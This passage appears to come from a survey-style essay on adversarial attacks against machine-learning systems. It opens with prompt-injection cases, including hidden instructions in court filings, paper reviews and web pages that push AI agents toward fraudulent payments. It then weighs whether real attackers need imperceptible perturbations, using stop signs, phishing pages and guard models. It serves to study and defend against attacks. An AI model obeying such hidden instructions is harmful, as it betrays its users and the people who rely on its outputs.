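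The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so there was no model for the hidden instructions to influence. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*, the judge punished the attempt itself, comparing it to a private message to the court that the other side can't answer. He wrote that a filing's integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". The plaintiff claimed he was auditing the court for AI use, but the text asked for a ruling in his favour, so his claim has the same weakness as the reviewer trap.

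The fake library's website relied less on concealment than it seems. The page openly asked human visitors to pay for a key and hid only the step-by-step instructions for AI agents, which are models that can act on a user's behalf. The fraudster's account had received some payments, but none for the amount requested, so there is no evidence that the trick worked outside the test. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, adds that no model fell for a fake site when it could compare it with the genuine one, so having the original helps machine observers as well as human ones.

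Larger surveys suggest that the practice is common but mostly crude. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that about 1% of 196,682 résumés contained hidden prompts, which a recruiter could have found. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found injected instructions on thousands of web pages. Most of the instructions were built from a small set of templates.

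Google searched an archive of public web pages for indirect prompt injections and found pranks and harmless requests as well as attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), but that percentage doesn't show how many cases there were in November. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns.

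### Treating text by its source

The obvious defence is to have the model follow instructions from the user and treat all other text as information. Developers can mark the source of each piece of text and train the model to respect the marks. But user instructions and outside text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so the model has to learn to treat them differently, and it can fail to do so. Rando and colleagues point out that this training mainly uses known attacks and that most tests are run in simulated environments. In their view, no existing kind of defence produces a system whose security anyone can quantify.

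So far, measured compliance has varied with what the hidden text asks for. Shortly before the ICML 2026 submission deadline, the conference's organisers found that most of the leading models they tried complied more than 80% of the time with the instruction to insert two phrases. In Zscaler's test, only 15% of models made the fraudulent payment. These results show that a model's record with one kind of instruction is a poor guide to its behaviour with another, but they can't show that models are more careful with money, because the tests used different models and tasks.

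Whether hidden instructions work also depends on what the user asks for. In Lin's informal trial, hidden demands for praise had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. A reviewer who just asks for a review gives the author's hidden instructions a better chance of working.

Software can also remove suspicious text before the model reads it, as the Brazilian court's software did. This protects the model only from instructions that the software recognises. The repeated templates found on the web should make instructions easier to recognise for now, but an attacker can reword an instruction as freely as a user can reword a request.

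A more dependable measure is to limit what the model can do after it reads outside text. A model without access to a payment system can't pay a fraudster, whatever instructions a web page contains. Forcepoint's researchers rate a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk. But a chatbot that can only summarise can still do harm in peer review, where a biased summary is what the attacker wants.

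## Whether real attackers need to go unnoticed

Hidden instructions in a court filing are useless once the judge notices them. Image researchers have often assumed that altering a photograph or road sign also fails if someone notices the change. Whether this is true depends on what the attacker wants, who sees the altered input and what that person can do about it.

### The argument in five premises

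An attacker has to make an imperceptible change only if five things are true:

1. An error by the model helps the attacker.
2. A person sees the input.
3. That person knows the original or would recognise tampering.
4. The attack fails if the person notices.
5. No cheaper method works.

If the person in the third premise knows the original, the attacker needs an indistinguishable change. Otherwise, a non-suspicious input is enough.

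The fourth premise separates a requirement from an advantage. Suppose that a method costs $k$ and fools the model with probability $s$, and that someone notices it with probability $d$. If a successful attack is worth $G$ when nobody notices and $g$ when somebody does, the method's expected value is

$$V=s\big[(1-d)\,G+d\,g\big]-k$$

If $g$ is zero or negative, the attacker gains nothing from an attack that someone notices. If $g$ is positive but smaller than $G$, going unnoticed helps but isn't necessary, and the attacker can trade it for a lower cost or a better chance of success.

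For example, let $G$ be 100. A subtle method works half the time, has a 10% chance of being noticed and costs 20. A crude method always works, has a 90% chance of being noticed and costs 1. If a noticed attack is worth nothing, the subtle method is worth 25 and the crude one 9. If a noticed attack keeps half its value, the subtle method is worth 27.5 and the crude one 54. With these numbers, the crude method is better whenever a noticed attack keeps more than about 19% of its value.

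An imperceptible change also doesn't affect how a person reads the input. A bank teller still correctly reads a cheque that the model misreads. Most such attacks therefore work only if nobody compares the model's answer with the input, and several of the usual examples fail because someone would make that comparison.

### The search for an example

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would realistically need an indistinguishable change, but were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". They accept that many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, because it might let them continue for longer or deny the attack. But an attacker who can't find an indistinguishable change may still succeed with a visible one or with a different starting input.

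They report that their search in 2018 found no example, and they allow that one might emerge later. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) make the stronger claim that no realistic scenario requires imperceptible adversarial examples. They had studied deployed systems with millions of users and had full access to the software. In their experience, most relevant attackers can't make tiny changes to a model's input, and those who can are free to make larger ones. They give no count of attacks, so their claim rests on informed judgement rather than measurement.

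The table applies the five premises to the examples that Gilmer and colleagues examined and to six others.

| Case | 1. Error helps | 2. Person sees input | 3. Original known or tampering recognisable | 4. Noticing defeats attack | 5. No cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Not reliably | No |
| Number plate | Only if nobody reviews the photograph | Yes | Yes | Often | No |
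| Cheque | Briefly | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Face-recognition checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Depends on the guard | Yes | No |
| Medical scan | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Usually no |
| Prohibited image and hash scan | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Advertisement and ad blocker | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No | Perhaps |
| Artist's protected picture | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | Perhaps |
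| AI image and detector | Yes | Yes | Tampering only | Sometimes | Doubtful |
| Harmless image and guard model | Yes | Yes | Tampering only | Mostly | Probably |

### Signs, plates, cheques and faces

The most common example is a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars ignore it. The first premise is doubtful because a safe car must already cope with signs that have blown over and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs on them. Drivers know what a stop sign looks like, so they could recognise tampering, but many would mistake a few stickers for graffiti and do nothing. The fifth premise fails because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, an attacker can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

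An attacker who wanted to discredit one manufacturer might prefer a subtle change to a sign over knocking it down. A fallen sign endangers every driver, and someone will soon put it back up, while a subtle change might affect only automated cars and stay in place for months. But subtle physical changes are unreliable. Evtimov and colleagues found that when the input is video, the model's answers vary widely from frame to frame, so the attack works in some frames and fails in others.

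Ivan Evtimov and Kevin Eykholt helped create the best-known sticker attack on stop signs, and both have since criticised the field's usual assumptions. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt and Ahmed (2024) say that these assumptions have encouraged attacks that "map poorly" to real situations. One is that the attacker can bypass any defence outside the model.

A driver who alters a number plate to mislead traffic cameras has a better reason to be subtle, since a police officer may look at the plate. But people can review the camera's photographs, and a driver who gets someone else's ticket can challenge it in court. The reviewer then reads the plate correctly, so fooling the model achieves little. Gilmer and colleagues expect such drivers to prefer methods that also defeat human reviewers, such as a retractable cover, fake mud or a clear spray meant to overexpose the plate in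 photographs.

Imperceptibly altering a cheque is probably worse for the attacker than ordinary forgery. Suppose someone alters a cheque so that a bank's model reads a larger amount than the one written. A teller who looks at the cash machine's image sees the smaller amount, and the bank reverses the payment. A competent forger changes the written amount, which fools the teller as well as the model.

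The same is true at a checkpoint where an attacker must pass for a particular authorised person. Researchers have designed glasses frames that make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. But a guard who compares the wearer with the photograph the system matched will see two different people. Gilmer and colleagues therefore expect the attacker to prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise that fools both the guard and the system. If the guard doesn't compare faces, the attacker only has to avoid looking suspicious.

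A conspicuous attack can even work against its own purpose. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) discusses a printed patch that stops face recognition when worn on a hat. Anyone who sees the patch can tell that the wearer is trying to avoid recognition, so it may attract more attention than an ordinary face would. Going unnoticed matters in this case, but the patch doesn't meet that requirement.

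### Medical scans and prohibited images

Raff and colleagues discuss an example from Finlayson and colleagues (2019) in which an attacker alters a medical scan so that a model changes its diagnosis from benign to cancer or the reverse. They argue that anyone with the access needed to alter the scan undetected could more easily change the patient's record.

Billing fraud would give the attacker a clearer motive. Suppose an insurer pays for an operation only if its model finds disease in the scan, and a clinic alters the scans of healthy patients. The model's error earns the clinic money, and an auditor who found signs of tampering would have evidence of fraud. If the hospital's archive still holds the original, the auditor could compare the two. The first four premises can therefore all hold.

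The fifth is weaker, because the clinic could submit a sick patient's scan under a healthy patient's name. An auditor might catch this by comparing the scan with the patient's earlier ones, so subtly altering the healthy patient's own scan would have some value. But a doctor who read the altered scan would still see a healthy patient, so the alteration helps only if the auditor checks for tampering but doesn't question the diagnosis.

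Some services look for prohibited images by computing a perceptual hash, a short code that is meant to change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, and comparing it with the codes of known prohibited images. The fourth and fifth premises both fail when someone sends such an image to a willing recipient. The sender wants the code to change, and the recipient doesn't mind a border or a crop, like the viewers of the pirated boxing match. The sender could also encrypt the file.

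### When the attacker wants the original to look good

Tramèr and colleagues (2019) studied ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance on the page. A website that wants to get an advertisement past such a blocker has a reason to keep any changes small, because an ugly advertisement may drive away readers and annoy the company that paid for it. The website does not need to deceive readers, who will recognise the advertisement anyway and have usually never seen an earlier version of it.

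The same reasoning applies to Glaze, a tool that artists use to alter their pictures before posting them online. The changes are meant to make image generators trained on the pictures learn the wrong style. Because they affect the model's training, the altered pictures are not strictly adversarial examples, but the limit on visible change is similar. The changes still work if a viewer notices them, but the artist wants them to be small because they spoil the picture.

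In both cases, the original is an ideal instance in Lowd and Meek's sense, and the distance from it measures a loss of quality, not a risk of discovery. A small visible flaw may then be acceptable if it makes the attack much more reliable. Easier methods may exist, but they can have other drawbacks. For example, an artist could post only small pictures with a large watermark, but this might spoil them more than Glaze would.

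### Two cases from 2026

Someone who posts an AI-generated picture as a real photograph may want to fool both the public and an automatic detector. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) allowed changes of up to 16/255 in a strip covering 22% of the picture's height, at the top or bottom, where people often put meme captions. They designed the changes to survive the resizing, compression and screenshots that pictures go through online.

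In the main results, the share of AI-generated pictures that one detector classified as real rose from 5.5% to 78%. The 78% figure is doubtful because, if half the test pictures are AI-generated, a detector that misses 78% of them can't be more than 61% accurate, but the same table lists its accuracy as 88.5%. A second analysis of the same detector, with the change in the bottom strip, gives a miss rate of 35.6%, which is consistent with its reported accuracy of 82%.

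The public has no original to compare with, so the picture only has to look like a photograph that someone has shared. Budhkar and colleagues did not test whether people notice the strip. If captions are as common as the researchers suggest, an attacker could hide the change in a conspicuous caption. An attacker who can test pictures on the detector could also generate new ones until it misses one. At a miss rate of 5.5%, there would be a 95% chance that the detector misses at least one of 53 independent, unaltered pictures.

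Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, describe a more promising case. Some AI services use a guard model, which checks each request and blocks it if it seems unsafe. The attacker, perhaps a competitor, posts harmless pictures online that the guard model will mistake for violent or sexual ones. People who use these pictures in ordinary requests are refused, and may come to distrust the service. If $\mathcal G$ is the guard model and $t$ the text that a user sends with picture $x$, the attacker wants a change $\delta$ with

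$$\mathcal G(x+\delta,\,t)=\text{unsafe for every realistic } t,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The attacker doesn't know $t$ in advance, so the attack makes the guard model's internal representation of the picture resemble those of many unsafe pictures and checks the result against a set of sample texts. With changes of up to 16/255, it succeeded on 75.6% to 85.9% of requests it had not used to prepare the pictures, depending on the guard model and dataset.

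A user who sees strange noise in a picture will probably choose another, so the attack fails at least for that user. In this case the attacker also benefits from leaving the user's own judgement intact, because the aim is for people to see that the refusal is wrong. Unaltered pictures are a poor substitute, since the four guard models blocked at most 0.4% of requests with the clean test pictures, though the team had chosen pictures that one of the models considered safe.

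The user has never seen the original picture, so the attacker's version only has to avoid looking suspicious, even if it can be distinguished from the original. Shi and colleagues support their claim of imperceptibility with LPIPS scores and sample pictures, but report no test with people.

The attack might also have little effect in practice, because pictures made for one guard model fooled the others at most 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues see this as an advantage for a competitor, whose own guard model would be unaffected. But it also means that many users of one service would have to pick up the altered pictures for the attack to have much effect.

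### What phishers do

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or used gradients. They began the project after a seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also uses data from a security company that detects phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords, with deep learning. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to review. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The team looked more closely at 100 evasive pages, whose screenshots are on the paper's companion website. The tricks on these pages had been known for decades.

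This is good evidence that simple tricks still cause problems for a modern detector. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because the sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. A successful gradient attack might make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and the experts would never have seen that page. The team's answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)", which is more cautious than the paper's title.

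Phishing is another case in which the attacker has to fool people. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues therefore study how users perceive pages designed to evade detectors. The victim remembers the bank's genuine page, so the phisher's page has to stay close to that one, however much it differs from the phisher's own first draft.

Apruzzese and colleagues explain the preference for simple methods by the resources they save. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, but the third-placed team may well have spent less effort overall once we count people's time.

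A real system also has defences beyond a single model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and the first layers are meant to stop attacks that rely on many queries. An attacker has to get past every layer and doesn't receive an immediate answer.

### Who has enough access

Access affects the fifth premise because a subtle change usually takes more knowledge of the model or more attempts than a crude one. The attack that drew random lines across handwritten digits, for example, needed a median of only six queries. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could do with their systems. Of these, 4.1% reported that outsiders had enough access for a white-box attack, while 34.6% reported enough for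 a black-box attack.

They also compared the number of queries that systems allowed with the number that published black-box attacks needed:

| Queries | Practitioners whose systems allow this many | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

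The other practitioners, about 19%, didn't answer. Most of the attacks need at least 100 queries, and about 29% of the systems allow that many. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often give the attacker too much access, but that every kind of attack they studied is possible somewhere. The survey doesn't show who has tried to attack these systems. It may also understate white-box access today, since anyone can download the guard models that Shi and colleagues attacked.

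Access is especially limited in network intrusion detection, where a model checks computer traffic for signs of an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see the model's gradients, that these systems aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries, and that the features depend on one another. The paper considers it more practical to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier studies of practicality ignored how modern models change over time. An attack built for last month's model may fail once the model has been retrained.

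Both papers cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of known gradient attacks, so they don't provide independent evidence on that point. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) makes a similar claim about security in general but also relies on earlier publications, so the agreement between the three papers is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What incident records leave out

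Raff and colleagues took most of their cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They excluded cases without independent details and attacks that did not use machine learning, then added some well-known research attacks. Several of the resulting eight cases were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that researchers had reported to the company concerned.

In one case, researchers got malware past the antivirus product Cylance by adding text that the product associated with safe programs. In another, researchers built a copy of a spam filter and used it to evade the original. Neither attack depended on a person failing to notice a small change.

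The clearest criminal example is a fraud against a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. The attackers stole photographs of other people, animated them with deepfakes and obtained $77 million. The deepfakes had to pass for living people, but the attackers had no reason to keep them close to any starting image.

These reviews date from 2022 and 2023, and collections of incidents have a more basic weakness. An attack that nobody notices doesn't get into them. If each attack has a probability $r$ of being recorded, $N$ independent attacks leave no record at all with probability

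$$(1-r)^N$$

If half of all attacks are discovered, the chance that none is on record falls below 5% after five attacks. If only 1% are discovered, that takes about 300 attacks. An empty record is therefore much weaker evidence against imperceptible attacks than against conspicuous ones.

But the gap in the records is not evidence that such attacks happen. Many attacks would leave other traces, such as missing money or a crashed car, even if nobody could see what had fooled the model, and an investigator who kept the input could test it later. The records support the claim that simple methods are common, but we can't tell from them how rare subtle ones are.

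### When subtlety is worth paying for

An attacker can have good reasons to be subtle even when subtlety isn't required. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of discovering an attack each day, so that it lasts ten days on average. If a subtler change lowers the chance to 1%, the average rises to 100 days. An attacker who earns money every day the attack lasts might accept a much higher cost to make the subtler change.

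This supports studying attacks at different levels of visibility, but not always requiring the change to be invisible. The attacker will stop making the change subtler when the drawbacks outweigh the further reduction in risk.

An attacker can keep deniability even when a change is visible, as long as the change has an innocent explanation. Mud on a number plate is easy to see but also easy to explain, while a faint printed pattern that exactly matches the output of an attack program is harder to explain once someone finds it.

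Raff and colleagues expect that if companies fix their other weaknesses, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option. They recommend that governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models prepare now, because their attackers have more resources or more to gain. The fifth premise may also begin to hold in cases where it fails today if software can do the work that now takes a skilled person days.

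Even rare attacks may justify a defence if each one is expensive. Raff and colleagues compare a normal model of accuracy $A$, which fails on every attacked input, with a robust model that treats attacked inputs like ordinary ones but loses $z$ in accuracy. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that come from attackers, and let $c_a$ and $c_n$ be the costs of an error on attacked and ordinary inputs. Ignoring the cost of training, their assumptions make the robust model worthwhile if

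$$z<\frac{p\,c_a\,A}{(1-p)\,c_n+p\,c_a}$$

If a standard model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and a successful attack costs a company as much as an ordinary error, a robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it becomes the worse choice. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much, the robust model can lose almost 48 points. The calculation greatly favours the robust model because it assumes that the model stops every attack, which no existing defence does. But it shows that a company can't dismiss a threat just because it is rare. It applies only if the defence covers the changes that attackers actually make, and a defence against small-norm changes may not.

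### Small changes as basic science

Small perturbations are still worth studying despite these doubts. The research behind the 2013 finding was not motivated by security, and Gilmer and colleagues list later studies of such errors that weren't either. Researchers who want to understand why a model generalises badly, or how it differs from human vision, can study errors revealed by tiny changes even if no criminal would ever use them.

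Raff and colleagues, who advise most companies against building robust models, agree. They argue that even without real attacks, it would be important to know what these models learn and why such harmless changes mislead them. The answer also affects how far users should trust a system. Ian Goodfellow adds in a footnote to Gilmer and colleagues' paper that basic research on small changes may later be useful for security.

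Small perturbations may also be popular for more mundane reasons. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* suggests that researchers like them because one short equation defines them and studying them requires no knowledge of a particular application. It also suggests that people may enjoy reading about them because the contrast between a tiny change and an absurd answer is funny and makes human vision look good. This is speculation, but the point about the short equation fits with the norm ball being easy to measure with.

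Some goals matter to both security and basic science. Gilmer and colleagues write that a model that withstood content-preserving changes in general, even just on handwritten digits, would be exciting for machine learning without any security motive. To test a defence against unanticipated changes, they suggest choosing several families of such changes, leaving one or more out of training, and measuring the model's accuracy on the omitted families. They consider this a limited test of security, but a more reliable one than searching for the worst case, because such searches often miss errors.
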